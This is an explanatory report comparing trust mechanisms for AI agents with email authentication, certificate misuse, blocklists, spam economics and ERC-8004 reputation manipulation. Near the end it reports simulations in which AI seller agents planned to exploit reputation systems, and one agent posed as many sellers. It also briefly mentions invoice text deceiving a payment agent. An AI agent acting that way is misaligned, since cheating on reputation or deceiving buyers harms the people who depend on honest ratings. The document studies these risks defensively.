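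There is also a conflict of interest, since GoDaddy runs an RA and its employees hold three of the five seats on the committee that oversees ANS. They might hesitate to remove their own employer. Google has a similar conflict because it makes Chrome and runs a CA, but its decisions to remove other CAs were public, and other browser makers could compare them with their own.

A kit's maker could solve the update problem by separating the list of trusted authorities from the rest of the software. The maker would publish a signed list every day, and each list would expire after a week. The kit would refuse to approve payments with an expired list. Within seven days, a removal would reach every agent that follows the rule, even if its operator never updated the code. An attacker who blocked the updates could stop payments but could not keep a removed authority in use for more than a week.

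The maker would gain a lot of power, because it could disconnect an honest registry or stop payments everywhere by failing to publish a list. Operators would probably want to be able to override its decisions, as companies can in Chrome. Agent Name Service lets each application decide what another agent may do, so for now a removal takes effect only where an operator chooses to apply it. Companies that bear the losses from fraud, such as banks and payment networks, may have the strongest reason to insist that operators apply removals, and could refuse payments from agents whose list has expired.

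## What a verified name does not show: email and phishing certificates

The thief's certificate for supplier-payments.example is correct because the thief controls that domain, so the CA has not certified the wrong party, a mistake for which browser makers can remove it. In about 2004, mail operators began checking which domain a message came from, but they ran into the same problem because spammers soon had verified domains too.

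### One message, three checks

Alice, at alice@example.com, writes to bob@example.net. Bob's mail server can run three checks on the message, using DNS records that the owner of example.com has published:

1. Sender Policy Framework (SPF) checks the sending machine. The owner lists the IP addresses that may send mail for example.com. Bob's server takes the domain from the return address, fetches the list and finds the address of Alice's server on it, so SPF passes.
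2. DomainKeys Identified Mail (DKIM) checks a signature. Alice's server signs hashes of the text and some of the header lines, and adds the signature to the message along with the name example.com. Bob's server fetches the public key from DNS and verifies the signature, so DKIM passes.
3. DMARC, short for Domain-based Message Authentication, Reporting and Conformance, compares these results with the "From" line that Bob sees. It passes if SPF or DKIM passed for a matching domain. Both passed for example.com, so DMARC passes too.

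*Domain-Based Message Authentication, Reporting, and Conformance (DMARC)* (Herr and Levine, 2026), the current standard, allows two kinds of match. Under the "relaxed" setting, which nearly all owners use, foo.example.com matches news.example.com because both belong to example.com. Under the "strict" setting, the two names must be identical. The owner also publishes a request for how receivers should handle messages that fail, which can be "none" (no specific handling), "quarantine" (treat them as suspicious) or "reject" (refuse them).

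DMARC checks whether the domain verified by SPF or DKIM matches the one in the "From" line, which neither SPF nor DKIM does. A thief can write alice@example.com in the "From" line, use thief.example in the return address and sign with thief.example's key. SPF and DKIM both pass because the thief owns thief.example and published its SPF and DKIM records. DMARC fails because thief.example does not match example.com.

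Suppose Alice writes to Bob's old university address, and the university forwards the message to example.net. SPF fails because the connection comes from the university's server, which is not on Alice's list. If the university doesn't change the signed parts of the message, the signature remains valid and DMARC still passes. A mailing list that adds a footer breaks the signature, so DMARC fails. To avoid this, list software now usually replaces the author's address in the "From" line with one of its own. Herr and Levine forbid receivers to refuse a message only because the owner asked for "reject", but expect many to do so anyway.

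Spammers exploit the same feature that lets forwarded mail pass verification. In a replay attack, a spammer opens an account with a respected mail provider and sends one advertisement to another address of their own. The provider signs the message, and the spammer sends the signed copy, unchanged, to a million people from other machines. The DKIM signature does not cover the delivery address that one server gives another, so it is valid on every copy. The provider can put an expiry time on its signatures, but if the time is too short, legitimate messages that arrive late will fail verification.

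Finally, suppose a thief registers example-com.example, publishes SPF, DKIM and DMARC records for it, and writes to Bob as alice@example-com.example. This message passes everything.

| Message | SPF | DKIM | DMARC |
|---|---|---|---|
| Alice's original | Pass | Pass | Pass |
| Forged "From" line, sent from thief.example | Pass, for thief.example | Pass, for thief.example | Fail |
| Forwarded unchanged | Fail | Pass | Pass |
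| Sent through a list that adds a footer | Pass, for the list's domain | Fail | Fail, unless the list changes the "From" line |
| Replayed by a spammer | Fail, or pass for another domain | Pass | Pass |
| Lookalike domain | Pass | Pass | Pass |

Herr and Levine acknowledge that DMARC covers only forgery of an exact domain. It does not check for similar domains, and it does not check the part of the address before the @ sign or the display name, so a thief can put "Alice Smith" in front of any address. A pass shows that the domain's owner authorised its use, but implies no judgment of the message or the owner.

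### Adoption, and what Google's rules changed

*Two Providers, a Stubborn Plateau and a Very Long Tail* (Berezin, 2026) found DMARC records at 458,467 of the million most popular domains in July 2026. Only 46.9 per cent of those records, or about 215,000, requested that receivers quarantine or reject all failing mail. EasyDMARC (2026), a company that sells DMARC services, found records at 52.1 per cent of the top 1.8 million domains, and 411,935 domains requested quarantine or rejection. The two counts use different lists, but in both, between 21 and 23 per cent of popular domains requested quarantine or rejection.

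An owner can have a good reason to start with "none". DMARC lets receivers send the owner reports on mail that uses the domain, and a large company may need months of reports to find every newsletter service and billing system that sends mail in its name. But Berezin found 90,746 domains, about a fifth of those with a record, whose record contains only the version label and "none". Their owners have not asked for reports, so the record does almost nothing for them.

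Many of them probably published it because Google and Yahoo required one. Since February 2024, anyone who sends 5,000 or more messages a day to Gmail accounts has had to authenticate them and make it easy to unsubscribe, according to Google's *Email sender guidelines FAQ*. Google began enforcing these rules more strictly in November 2025, with temporary and permanent rejections of messages that don't comply.

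Google reported that, as a result, Gmail users received 65 per cent fewer unauthenticated messages, a drop of 265 billion in 2024, and that 50 per cent more bulk senders followed good security practice. These figures come from Valimail's *Google stats show why DMARC and email authentication matter*, which repeats them from Forbes. If the percentage and the total refer to the same period, about 143 billion unauthenticated messages still arrived. An earlier, looser requirement had already cut unauthenticated mail by 75 per cent, according to Google's *New Gmail protections for a safer, less spammy inbox*.

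The drop shows how quickly a large mailbox provider can change what senders do. It doesn't measure how much spam disappeared, because a spammer's messages also leave the "unauthenticated" count once the spammer adds a signature. Berezin also concludes that the rules led more domain owners to publish DMARC records but not to enforce them. The share of owners enforcing DMARC fell by 0.44 percentage points in the 30 days before the July count.

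### Spam that passes

Spammers adopted SPF almost as soon as it was introduced. The email filter company CipherTrust announced in *Spammers Are Also Adopting SPF Standard* (2004) that 34 per cent more spam than legitimate mail was passing SPF, and that a spam message was three times as likely to pass as to fail. The company had analysed about two million messages from more than 1,000 customers, according to TechNewsWorld's *Survey Finds Spammers Embracing Sender Authentication*.

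The 34 per cent figure compares numbers of messages, so it depends on how much spam there was. Suppose a company received four spam messages for every legitimate one, and 134 spam messages passed for every 100 legitimate ones that did. A legitimate message was then still about three times as likely to pass. Bortzmeyer (2004), in *Spammers Skirt IP Authentication Attempts*, called the study very weak and found few SPF records among the spam in his own mailbox. Another security company, MX Logic, put the share of spam with SPF records at 10 per cent, according to eWeek. Spammers had clearly started to use SPF, but nobody had a reliable figure for how many.

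*How is E-mail Sender Authentication Used and Misused?* (Mori, Takahashi and colleagues, 2011) provides better evidence. It compares the SPF result of each message in a month of mail logs from one company network, almost four million messages, with the verdict of a commercial spam filter. The last column omits the few messages that the filter put in neither group.

| SPF result | Spam | Legitimate | Share that was spam |
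|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Pass | 174,380 | 1,073,666 | 14% |
| Neutral | 22,750 | 24,933 | 48% |
| Soft fail (probably not authorised) | 108,517 | 156,097 | 41% |
| Fail | 85,152 | 24,574 | 78% |
| No result | 1,175,843 | 1,065,464 | 52% |
| All messages | 1,566,642 | 2,344,734 | 40% |

In this network, a pass lowered the chance that a message was spam from 40 per cent to 14 per cent, so it was useful evidence but did not rule out spam. A server that rejected every message that got a "fail" would have lost 24,574 legitimate messages. The table also leaves out a lot of spam, much of it from hacked home computers, because the network turned away many suspicious connections before they reached the log.

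Mori and colleagues found SPF records at 37 per cent of the domains on a leading list of spam domains, compared with 58 per cent of the 500 most popular websites. Some spammers authorised every IP address on the internet, so any hacked computer could send mail for their domain and pass the SPF check. Others listed the addresses of respected providers such as Google, apparently to make their domain look legitimate.

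Recent estimates of the share of phishing emails that pass DMARC vary widely. The security company Darktrace (2026) detected 32 million phishing emails in 2025, and 70 per cent of them passed, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *Darktrace Flags 32 Million Phishing Emails in 2025 as Identity Attacks Intensify*. An earlier Darktrace report, covering December 2023 to July 2024, put the share at 62 per cent, according to BetaNews' *62 percent of phishing emails pass DMARC checks*. But *Characterizing the Networks Sending Enterprise Phishing Emails* (2024), which used data up to 2021, found that 10.4 per cent of phishing emails and fewer than half of clean emails passed.

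The sevenfold gap may not be due entirely to phishers improving over the four years. DMARC became much more common among all senders during that time. Darktrace also counts only what its own product detects, so if a customer's mail provider has already removed most of the messages that fail DMARC, most of the rest will pass. Both sources still show that a pass is poor evidence that a sender is honest. In the academic study, authentication results were the least useful features for telling phishing from clean mail.

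Only 1.6 million of the 32 million phishing emails in Darktrace's figures came from newly created domains. Registering fresh domains, the usual explanation for how phishers pass, can therefore account for at most about 7 per cent of the 22.4 million emails that passed. The rest must have come from older domains. Their senders could have bought lapsed names, hacked accounts or used ordinary mail services that anyone can join. An agent registry that distrusts new names would therefore miss most attackers of this kind.

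A bank that enforces DMARC can still stop most forgeries of its exact domain at receivers that follow its policy. DMARC also gives receivers a reliable name on which to base a sender's reputation, because a message that passes comes from a source the domain's owner authorised.

### Certificates with "PayPal" in the name

Website certificates had a similar problem once Let's Encrypt made them free. In March 2017, Vincent Lynch of The SSL Store, which sells certificates, searched for Let's Encrypt certificates with "PayPal" in the domain name and found 15,270 issued since the start of 2016. From a random sample, he estimated that 96.7 per cent of them, or about 14,766, were for phishing sites. The SSL Store had a commercial interest in criticising a free competitor, but anyone could repeat the search in the public logs.

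Let's Encrypt had set out its defence in October 2015, before it opened to the public. It aimed to encrypt the whole web, because people on a shared network can read or alter unencrypted pages, including harmless ones. A CA sees a domain name only briefly, often before the site has any content, and a phisher can put up the fake login page an hour later. Browsers and search engines check pages continuously and can warn users about a dangerous one. A CA that judged content would also decide who may run a secure website, and a site that criticises PayPal has a legitimate reason to use the company's name.

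Critics replied that companies had taught the public for years to look for the padlock, and that a CA could easily refuse obvious phishing names. Let's Encrypt did make one concession, which was to check applicants against Google's list of dangerous sites until 2019.

The defence is mostly right. A filter for "paypal" would miss "paypa1", and a phisher refused by one CA could try another. Removing the certificate would leave the fake page online. The damage came from many people taking the padlock to mean that the site was safe, when it meant that nobody could listen in on their connection.

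### The other Stripe

CAs had already tried to sell a stronger certificate, called extended validation (EV), for which they check that a company legally exists and that the applicant is authorized to act for it. Browsers used to display the company's name beside the web address, often in green.

In December 2017, the security researcher Ian Carroll showed that a verified company name could still mislead users. He registered a company called "Stripe, Inc" in Kentucky for $100 and bought an EV certificate for $77, with less than an hour of work. The payments company Stripe is incorporated in Delaware, but American states do not stop each other from registering the same name. Browsers displayed the same company name for Carroll's site as for the real Stripe, and Safari hid the web address. The CA, Comodo, had checked a real company, but it later revoked the certificate even though the details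 were correct.

Apple removed the company name from Safari's address bar in 2018. Chrome and Firefox moved it to a panel that users had to click to open in autumn 2019. Google's researchers had found that people entered passwords and card numbers just as readily when the name was missing, so even an accurate name had little effect on their behavior.

Software could make better use of these certificates than people did, because an agent instructed to check a field will check it every time. EV certificates also contain the company's place of registration and registration number, which distinguish the Kentucky company from the Delaware one. If the supply contract includes the supplier's registration number, the payment agent can compare it with the number in the certificate and reject a company that merely shares the supplier's name.

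The same certificate would do harm if the agent trusted its holder more just for having it. Courtney and colleagues expect an EV certificate to raise an agent's identity score in the separate services that would rate ANS agents. Carroll's company would have received that increase as easily as the real Stripe.

### A signed description can be false

Suppose a buyer's agent needs a contract translated and finds a signed agent card for a translation agent. According to the card, the translation agent translates legal German into English and deletes every document after use. The signature ties this description to its author's key, but it would be just as valid if the translation agent translated badly and kept every document.

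The buyer can test the translation claim with a short passage whose correct translation it already knows. *Infrastructure for AI Agents* (Chan, Wei and colleagues, 2025) similarly notes that a customer can use software to check code written by a programming agent without knowing how reliable the agent is in general. The deletion claim is harder to test because the buyer cannot see the other operator's computers.

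Signing a description is still useful if the description turns out to be false. The buyer can show a court or a payment company exactly what the operator promised, and the operator cannot plausibly claim that someone else wrote it. This helps most when the operator is a company that the buyer can find and sue, and very little when the key belongs to a thief who will soon abandon the domain.

Agents' signatures also need protection against replay. After an operator lowers a spending limit or withdraws a skill, the old card still has a valid signature, so an attacker could present it to a client that has never seen the new one. Cards that clients rely on for payments should contain a version and an expiry date. Signed requests should name their recipient, as those in Web Bot Auth already do.

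### Audits of a model that changes

An operator can ask an outside auditor to certify facts about an agent that the operator's own signature cannot prove. Chan and colleagues suggest certifying which tools an agent can use, how much it may do without human approval and how it handles sensitive information. They say a certificate should cover only what an auditor can feasibly know, and warn that it may be impossible to set a useful limit on how often an agent will break a safety rule.

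A simple calculation shows part of the difficulty. If an agent makes a serious mistake in a share *p* of cases, its chance of passing *n* independent tests is

(1 − *p*)ⁿ.

To be 95 per cent confident that the agent fails in fewer than one case in 10,000, a tester needs about 30,000 tests without a failure, because 0.9999³⁰⁰⁰⁰ is about 0.05. Software can run that many tests, at least when it can also mark the answers. But the result holds only for cases like those tested, and an attacker will search for a case the tester did not think of.

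The result also holds only for the version the tester examined. If the operator updates its agent every week and an auditor examines it once a year, users will be dealing with an unaudited version for about 51 weeks out of 52.

The sample agent card in the ANS draft illustrates this problem. It is for version 1.5.0 of a customer support agent, registered on 5 March 2026 according to the sample log entry. The card refers to an audit report from 15 January, 49 days earlier, that is valid until January 2027. The entry for the report gives its issuer, dates and hash, but has no field for the agent version the auditor examined. The operator could copy the entry into the cards for versions 1.6.0 and 2.0.0, and the hash would still match. The card also lists the agent's software components, and the operator itself issued that list.

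The report in the example, however, is a SOC 2 report, which covers a company's security procedures over a period rather than testing one model, so it can still be useful after the model is updated. An auditor could confirm, for instance, that the supplier tests every release and records who approved it. This is indirect evidence about the new version, but it is better than a test of the old one.

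Auditors can be careless too. Chan and colleagues describe how TRUSTe, later TrustArc, certified websites' privacy policies but often failed to carry out the checks it advertised. They cite a 2009 study by the economist Benjamin Edelman, which found that websites with the company's certificate were significantly less trustworthy than those without one. Dubious sites had the most to gain from a certificate, and the company did too little to keep them out.

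Operators could make audits more useful by tying each certificate to a hash of everything the auditor tested, including the model, its instructions and its list of tools. Any change would then invalidate the certificate, and the operator would have to rerun the automated tests before release. A client would still need proof that the tested system was the one answering its requests, a problem ANS leaves for future work. An operator that rents its model from another company would also need to know when that company changes the model, and may be unable to hash it.

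An operator can make some claims about an agent true regardless of how the model behaves. If the buyer's bank refuses any transfer over $10,000 without a person's approval, the limit holds after every model update, even when text in a supplier's invoice deceives the payment agent. An auditor can test that limit at the bank without predicting what the model will do. A rule that the agent must "be careful with large payments" doesn't give this protection, even if someone audited it recently.

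## Blocklists, reputation and the price of sending

A bank can hold a payment agent to a spending limit because the bank moves the money, but a mail server has no such control over strangers. It has to accept or refuse each message based on the information it has about the sender, and a verified domain is not evidence of good conduct. Mail operators therefore began to record how senders behaved. Others tried to put a price on sending, or to cut off the companies that spammers depended on.

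### One query to a blocklist

A DNS blocklist is a list of suspect IP addresses that any mail server can consult through DNS. Suppose a machine at 192.0.2.50 connects to Bob's server. The server reverses the four numbers, adds the list's domain and looks up 50.2.0.192.blocklist.example. If the machine is on the list, the lookup returns an address such as 127.0.0.2, whose last number usually indicates why the machine was listed. If it isn't, DNS replies that the name does not exist. The lookup takes milliseconds, so Bob's server can refuse the connection before it receives any of the message.

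Much of the listing of IP addresses is automatic. Blocklist operators run spam traps, which are email addresses that no real person uses, so almost anything sent to them is unwanted. Some lists also cover whole ranges of IP addresses, such as those of home internet connections, that have no reason to deliver mail directly. An IP address listed for sending mail to a trap typically comes off the list once the spam stops, or once its owner repairs the machine and asks for removal.

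In spring 2008, researchers checked one blocklist against 40,864 hijacked computers that they had watched sending spam. The list included 81 per cent of the computers at some point, and about 62 per cent before they received their orders for the campaign. Those added later typically took an hour and a half to appear. But some mail domains used no blocklist, and spam kept reaching them at the same rate.

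A listing can ruin a company that depends on bulk email. In 2006 an American marketing firm, e360 Insight, sued Spamhaus, a London organisation that published several widely used blocklists, for listing it. Spamhaus denied that an Illinois court had authority over it and stopped defending the case, so the court awarded e360 $11.7 million by default, and no court decided whether the listing was fair. An appeals court threw out that sum, the lower court reduced it to $27,002, and in 2011 the appeals court cut it to $3 because e360 had not proved its losses.

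In practice, a blocklist's operator is accountable mainly to the mail providers that use the list. If the list blocks too much legitimate mail, the providers' customers complain and the providers stop using it.

### Scores, filters and complaints

Large receivers combine blocklists with other evidence. *How much did shutting down McColo help?* (Clayton, 2009) describes the chain of checks at a British internet provider with about 150,000 customers. Depending on the customer, the provider refused mail from blocklisted addresses, mail to addresses that did not exist, and mail from software that broke the rules of SMTP. It also temporarily rejected some messages, because legitimate servers try again and much spam software did not. On different days in autumn 2008, these checks removed between 32 and 56 per cent of the spam before it reached the provider's content filter.

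A content filter estimates how likely a message is to be spam from the words and links in it. In the simplest kind, each clue multiplies the odds of spam. Suppose 40 per cent of incoming mail is spam, which makes the odds 2 to 3, and a certain phrase is 50 times as common in spam as in legitimate mail. A message containing that phrase has odds of 100 to 3, or a 97 per cent chance of being spam. The sender's record can also be a clue. If that record is 100 times as common among legitimate messages as among spam, the odds fall to 1 to 3, and the message probably gets through. This is why criminals work hard to take over domains with good reputations.

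Mailbox providers also count how often users press the "report spam" button. Google wants bulk senders to keep their complaint rate below 0.1 per cent and never reach 0.3 per cent. A company that sends 5,000 messages in a day would reach the upper limit with 15 complaints. The limit works because a Gmail account takes some effort to open and keep. If anyone could easily create thousands of accounts, a company could use them to report its rival's newsletters until Google blocked them.

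### What a spam message earned

Filters lower a spammer's income. In 2008, researchers estimated that income by taking over part of Storm, a network of hijacked computers that advertised an online pharmacy. They changed the links in its messages to lead to a copy of the shop, which recorded visits but sold nothing. Storm sent almost 350 million of these messages in 26 days. The site received visits from about 10,500 addresses, not counting automated scanners, and 28 visitors tried to buy something. Their orders would have come to $2,731.88.

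The revenue per message was therefore

$2,731.88 / 350,000,000 ≈ $0.0000078,

or less than a thousandth of a cent. A fee of one thousandth of a cent would have cost the spammers $3,500 and turned the campaign into a loss, even if the pills had cost them nothing. The going rate for hiring someone to send spam was about $80 per million messages, ten times what these messages earned. The researchers concluded that Storm's owners were probably running the pharmacy campaign themselves.

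"Spamalytics" estimated that the whole Storm botnet might earn $3.5 million a year from pharmacy spam, based on observing about 1.5 per cent of the network. That figure extrapolates from 28 orders in one campaign, so it could be far off. But even if revenue per message were ten times higher, a fee of less than a hundredth of a cent per message would be enough to make the spam unprofitable.

Like a registration fee, this would not deter a thief who needs only one successful $50,000 fraud.

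### Postage in computing time

Collecting a tiny fee from every sender would need a payment system they all used. In 1992 Cynthia Dwork and Moni Naor proposed requiring each sender's computer to do some computation instead. In the best-known version, hashcash, the sender's software combines the recipient's address, the time and a trial value, and hashes the result. It keeps changing the trial value until the hash begins with a required number of zero bits. If the first 20 bits must be zero, this takes about a million attempts (2²⁰) on average, but the recipient needs only one hash to check the answer.

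In *“Proof-of-Work” Proves Not to Work* (2004), Laurie and Clayton calculated how hard the puzzle would have to be to deter spammers. They assumed that a spammer bought computers that each cost about $1 a day to own and run, and wanted to earn another $1 a day from each. If advertisers paid 0.1 cents per message, as they once had, each machine needed to send 2,000 messages a day. A puzzle that took 43 seconds per message would limit each machine to that number.

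But spammers were already using other people's computers. Laurie and Clayton assumed a pool of a million hijacked machines, each of which would have had to send 47,000 messages a day to match the volume of spam in June 2004. To reduce spam to 1 per cent of honest mail, the puzzle would have to take 346 seconds per message, which would limit each machine to 250 messages a day.

A computer that sent no spam averaged about 60 messages a day, a quarter of that limit, but many sent far more. In one day's records from a British provider, 1.56 per cent of customers exceeded four times the average. The limit was more restrictive when applied by the hour, because spam software runs all night while people often switch on a computer just before they write. Spread evenly over the day, it came to about 11 messages an hour, which would have delayed 13 per cent of customers.

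These figures already exempt mailing lists, which Laurie and Clayton considered impossible to run without an exemption. Without it, a shop with 100,000 subscribers would need 400 days of one computer's time to send a single newsletter.

The Storm figures make hijacking look even more decisive. A one-second puzzle would limit a computer to 86,400 messages a day, which would bring in 67 cents at Storm's rate. A bought machine cost $1 a day, so a very easy puzzle might have been enough to stop spammers who paid for their equipment, but Storm ran on hijacked computers that its owners had not paid for.

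According to CircleID, Dwork agreed that hijacked machines made the scheme unusable. CircleID also describes a repair proposed by Camp and Liu, who combined the puzzles with reputation so that the work a server had to do depended on its record. They noted that a machine just starting to send mail had a more than 95 per cent chance of sending spam. Requiring a lot of work from newcomers makes sense given those odds, but it also burdens the few honest ones, and a spammer can avoid it by hijacking a machine with a good record.

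### Where spammers had few alternatives

McColo, a Californian company, hosted the servers that controlled several large networks of hijacked computers used to send spam. Complaints to McColo achieved little. The Washington Post then showed the results of an investigation to the two firms that connected McColo to the internet. They disconnected it on 11 November 2008, and the hijacked computers stopped receiving instructions.

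Spamhaus saw attempts to deliver spam fall by about 60 per cent. Other reports put the fall at anywhere from 5 to 90 per cent, and the low figures probably came from networks that counted only the spam their blocklists had let through. At Clayton's provider, messages to non-existent addresses fell from as many as 900,000 a day to about 50,000. Blocklists there also caught a smaller share of the remaining spam, so a mail operator that relied on them alone would have noticed a smaller improvement.

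McColo got back online for a few hours through another carrier, and its computers started sending again. The spammers found other hosts, and in April *Spam levels recover* (Martin, 2009) reported that volumes had returned to their pre-shutdown level. *Analyzing the aftermath of the McColo shutdown* (2009) found the same recovery in a security company's data.

Banks were much harder for spammers to replace, because few would take such customers. Researchers who bought goods from spam-advertised shops reported in 2011 that three banks handled the payments for over 95 per cent of the products in their study, mostly medicines, fake luxury goods and pirated software.

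| What the spammer loses | Alternatives at the time | Cost of a replacement |
|---|---|---|
| A domain | About 900 registrars | Often under $1 |
| A server | Thousands of hosting firms, millions of hacked computers | From about $30 a month |
| A merchant account | A handful of willing banks | Days or weeks of checks, and money the old bank may keep |

Brand owners began to use this weakness. They bought a fake product, identified the seller's bank from the card payment and complained to Visa or Mastercard. KrebsOnSecurity reported that the sellers' accounts generally went out of use within a month. In a follow-up to the bank study, 48 accounts drew complaints. The sellers behind 33 of them then moved to another bank, those behind five stayed with the same bank, and those behind ten could no longer take the researchers' payments.

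Those ten are 21 per cent of the total, only slightly more than the 18 per cent among accounts that closed without a known complaint. Complaints mostly forced sellers to move to new accounts. Moving was expensive, because a bank could keep more than $1 million of a seller's takings. The pirated-software trade suffered badly because the owners of the software brands pursued every new account, and one sales network told its members that it was closing until it found another bank. Some pharmacies tried to exclude test buyers by demanding photo identification, and one of their marketers complained that only about a tenth of orders were now going through.

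### Two companies receive the mail

Spam control has become much easier to organise as fewer companies handle email, but those companies have gained power over everyone else. Berezin found that the share of popular mail-receiving domains running their own mail server fell from 44.6 per cent in 2016 to 22.4 per cent in July 2026. Google now receives mail for 21.8 per cent of these domains, Microsoft for 16.8 per cent and the next company for 1.9 per cent.

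Google and Microsoft's combined share of domains was about 24 per cent in late 2019, according to *Measuring Basic Load-Balancing and Fail-Over Setups for Email Delivery* (2020), and is now 38.6 per cent. The real rise may be slightly larger, because the older count included domains that used either company even as a backup. *Who's Got Your Mail?* (Liu, Akiwate and colleagues, 2021) also found that a few providers had become more dominant over the four years before the study. All three sources counted domains, so they do not show what share of messages or people the two companies serve.

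None of these measurements shows that spam caused the shift. A small firm may prefer Google because it doesn't want to maintain a server. But Berezin, who works for an email marketing company, thinks a new independent server has particular trouble getting its mail accepted at scale. One reader who runs a small server for family replied that Google usually marked the server's mail as spam and Hotmail claimed the server was on a blocklist. Berezin explained that the blocklist in such cases is nearly always Microsoft's internal one. Microsoft has a form for requesting removal, but some senders never get a reply.

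This is only one person's experience, and nobody seems to have measured how much honest mail from small servers disappears. But large providers have a clear incentive to distrust new senders. If over 95 per cent of new senders are spammers, a provider that distrusts all of them will rarely be wrong, and most of its users will never learn which honest messages they missed. A public blocklist that made the same mistake could lose its users, but the owner of a small server can reach Gmail users only through Gmail.

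### Praise for a fraction of a cent

A reputation system for agents also has to handle newcomers, and an agent can become a newcomer again at any time. Suppose every agent starts with a score of 50 out of 100 and committing fraud reduces it to 10. A fraudulent agent can return to 50 by abandoning its identity and registering another. If new agents start at zero instead, the fraudulent agent gains nothing by registering again, but honest newcomers cannot find their first customers.

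The largest test so far is ERC-8004, a standard for registering agents and publishing ratings of them on a blockchain, a public ledger maintained by many computers. It launched on the Ethereum blockchain on 29 January 2026 and soon spread to two cheaper ones, BSC and Base. Xiong, Li and colleagues (2026) collected all ERC-8004 records on the three blockchains up to 13 May for *Can Trustless Agents Be Trusted?*, covering about 173,000 agents and 155,000 ratings. Most of the agents were placeholders. Only 3 per cent on Ethereum, 4 per cent on BSC and 15 per cent on Base had both a valid description and a service to offer. *Agent-to-Agent Finance* (2026) cites a second study that also found many registrations and little activity.

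The ratings were in worse shape. An agent's owner may not rate it, but the owner can open another account and rate it from there. The registry's summary function takes a plain average, and a rating can be almost any number. To move an agent with *n* ratings and an average of *m* to a target *t*, an attacker submits one rating of

(*n* + 1)*t* − *nm*.

The agent with the most ratings had 1,552 of them and an average of 99.9. A single rating of about −155,000 would reduce its average to zero.

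Capping ratings at 100 would stop this trick, but the attacker could still send several ratings. Raising the average of *n* ratings from *m* to *t* takes *n*(*t* − *m*)/(100 − *t*) ratings of 100, rounded up. For example, an agent with two ratings that average 85 needs one rating of 100 to reach 90. On each blockchain, the median agent could reach 90 with one extra rating, which cost 5.5 cents on Ethereum, 0.42 cents on BSC and 0.27 cents on Base. Using the median rating instead of the average would better resist extreme values. But if an agent has only two honest ratings, three false ones would form a majority, and on Base they would cost less than a cent in total.

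Xiong and colleagues flagged 73.5 per cent of reviewers on Ethereum, 59.2 per cent on BSC and 90.6 per cent on Base for coordinated behaviour typical of one party posing as many. Without the flagged reviewers' ratings, 86.8 per cent of the rated agents on Base would have no rating. The flags are inferred from patterns, so some may be wrong. At least 98.7 per cent of the ratings on every blockchain came with no proof that the reviewer had paid the agent or given it a task, which is more direct evidence that the ratings mean little.

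The standard's designers warn against using an average of unfiltered ratings as a trust score, and they expect outside services to decide which reviewers count. Those services would still have to work from the same ratings. Filtering by subject doesn't make the ratings comparable, because some reviewers used a five-point scale and others a hundred-point scale under the same label, and hundreds of entries on Base were revenue figures.

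A thief can also buy a reputation. Each ERC-8004 identity is a token that its owner can sell, and the ratings are recorded under the token's number. After a sale, the registry clears the old owner's payment address but keeps the ratings, so the buyer gets them. Buying a lapsed domain brings much the same advantage, but the ERC-8004 standard itself provides for the sale of identities.

AI models may take up these methods without prompting. *Strategic Exploitation in LLM Agent Markets* (2026) put AI sellers in a simulated market where buyers could judge them only by reputation. When the experimenters probed the sellers' intentions, all of them planned to exploit the end of the game, when a bad rating could no longer hurt them. About 23 per cent showed signs of exploiting the fact that a rating counts the same for a cheap sale as for an expensive one. These were intentions in a simulation, so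 they don't show how often real agents cheat. *Agent Bazaar* (2026) simulated a single AI agent that posed as many sellers and wrote a different-looking listing for each, which removes one of the signs by which people used to recognise mass-produced fakes.

### Making false praise cost something

Requiring proof of payment with each rating makes false ratings more expensive only if the money goes to somebody the thief does not control. Otherwise, the thief can pay their own agent from a second account and get the money back, so each false rating still costs only the transaction fee.

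*Anduin* (Ramji, Zeng and colleagues, 2026) builds ratings on this principle, using 66 million payments made by agents over 157 days. The payments total $6.1 million, or about nine cents each. One of its methods treats each payment as a pipe with a capacity equal to the amount paid, and calculates how much could flow from a buyer to an unfamiliar seller. Suppose a buyer has paid a trusted translation service $50, and another customer has paid the same service $20 and an unfamiliar data seller $30. The route runs from the buyer through the translation service and the other customer to the data seller. Its narrowest pipe is $20, so the data seller's rating from this route is 20. A thousand fake customers who pay only the data seller add nothing, because no pipe connects them to anyone the buyer trusts. To create that connection, they would have to spend real money at the translation service,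 and they would not get it back.

In simulated attacks on 813 buyers, manipulating the ratings cost 20 per cent of those buyers' total spending. That was about 23 times harder than fooling a common method that recommends what similar customers bought. The work comes from Circle, which issues a digital currency that many agents pay with and so would benefit if on-chain payments became the basis of reputation.

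This is good protection for nine-cent purchases. If the same ratio holds for a single buyer who has spent $100, an attacker can distort that buyer's ratings for about $20, which is little compared with a next order worth $50,000. Reputation therefore needs a limit on what it allows. *AgentValve* (2026) proposes limiting how much an agent may pay a provider, based on a network of trust relationships. The possible loss then depends on the links that honest participants have extended to the attacker's identities, however many the attacker invents.

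*Risks and Controls for Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) points out that an attacker can take over other people's agents instead of creating new ones. A hijacked agent comes with real customers and a payment history, much as the computers in the Storm botnet came with electricity and internet connections that their owners had paid for.

A deposit is simpler. The seller puts down money that the buyer receives if a neutral party confirms fraud. Fully protecting one $50,000 payment requires a $50,000 deposit. If a dishonest seller takes $50,000 from each of 20 buyers before the first one complains, that deposit covers 5 per cent of their losses. The system could reserve part of the deposit for each unfinished order, but then an attacker could block an honest seller by placing orders and never completing them. Deposits suit repeated small orders and established companies with money to spare, but they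 keep out the newcomers who most need a way to prove themselves.

### Indexes, payment companies and gatekeepers

The Agent Name Service leaves scoring to competing "trust indexes". Courtney and colleagues want any organisation to be able to run one, using the public registration logs and outside records of payments and disputes. Each index would publish its scores as signed statements that clients would use when deciding what an agent may do.

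An agent can raise its score partly through paperwork. It gains points for a certificate that names a company, for hosting a signed card and for attaching a receipt from the log. The thief at supplier-payments.example can get the card and the receipt in an afternoon. The draft calls for scores with several dimensions, and clients should keep these separate so that perfect documents cannot make up for a record of disputed payments. Dispute records are also the hardest part to obtain, because they belong mostly to banks, marketplaces and card companies, and the draft does not explain why those companies would share them.

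Competition between indexes will help only if the people choosing an index are the ones harmed when it is wrong. Mail server operators, for example, chose their own blocklists and had to deal with the errors. If agents' operators pay for their own scores, they will prefer the most generous index, as operators of dubious websites once sought out a privacy certificate with lax requirements. The draft leaves fees for a later document.

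Payment companies already have the records and the power to act on them. They could be as effective against dishonest agents as the banks were against spam shops, as long as opening a new account remains slow and costly. On a blockchain, anyone can open one instantly for free. The issuer of a digital dollar can freeze an account, and an exchange can refuse to turn its contents into cash, but by then the thief may have moved the money. For a $50,000 invoice, a bank transfer that the bank can delay is safer than an instant payment that nobody can reverse.

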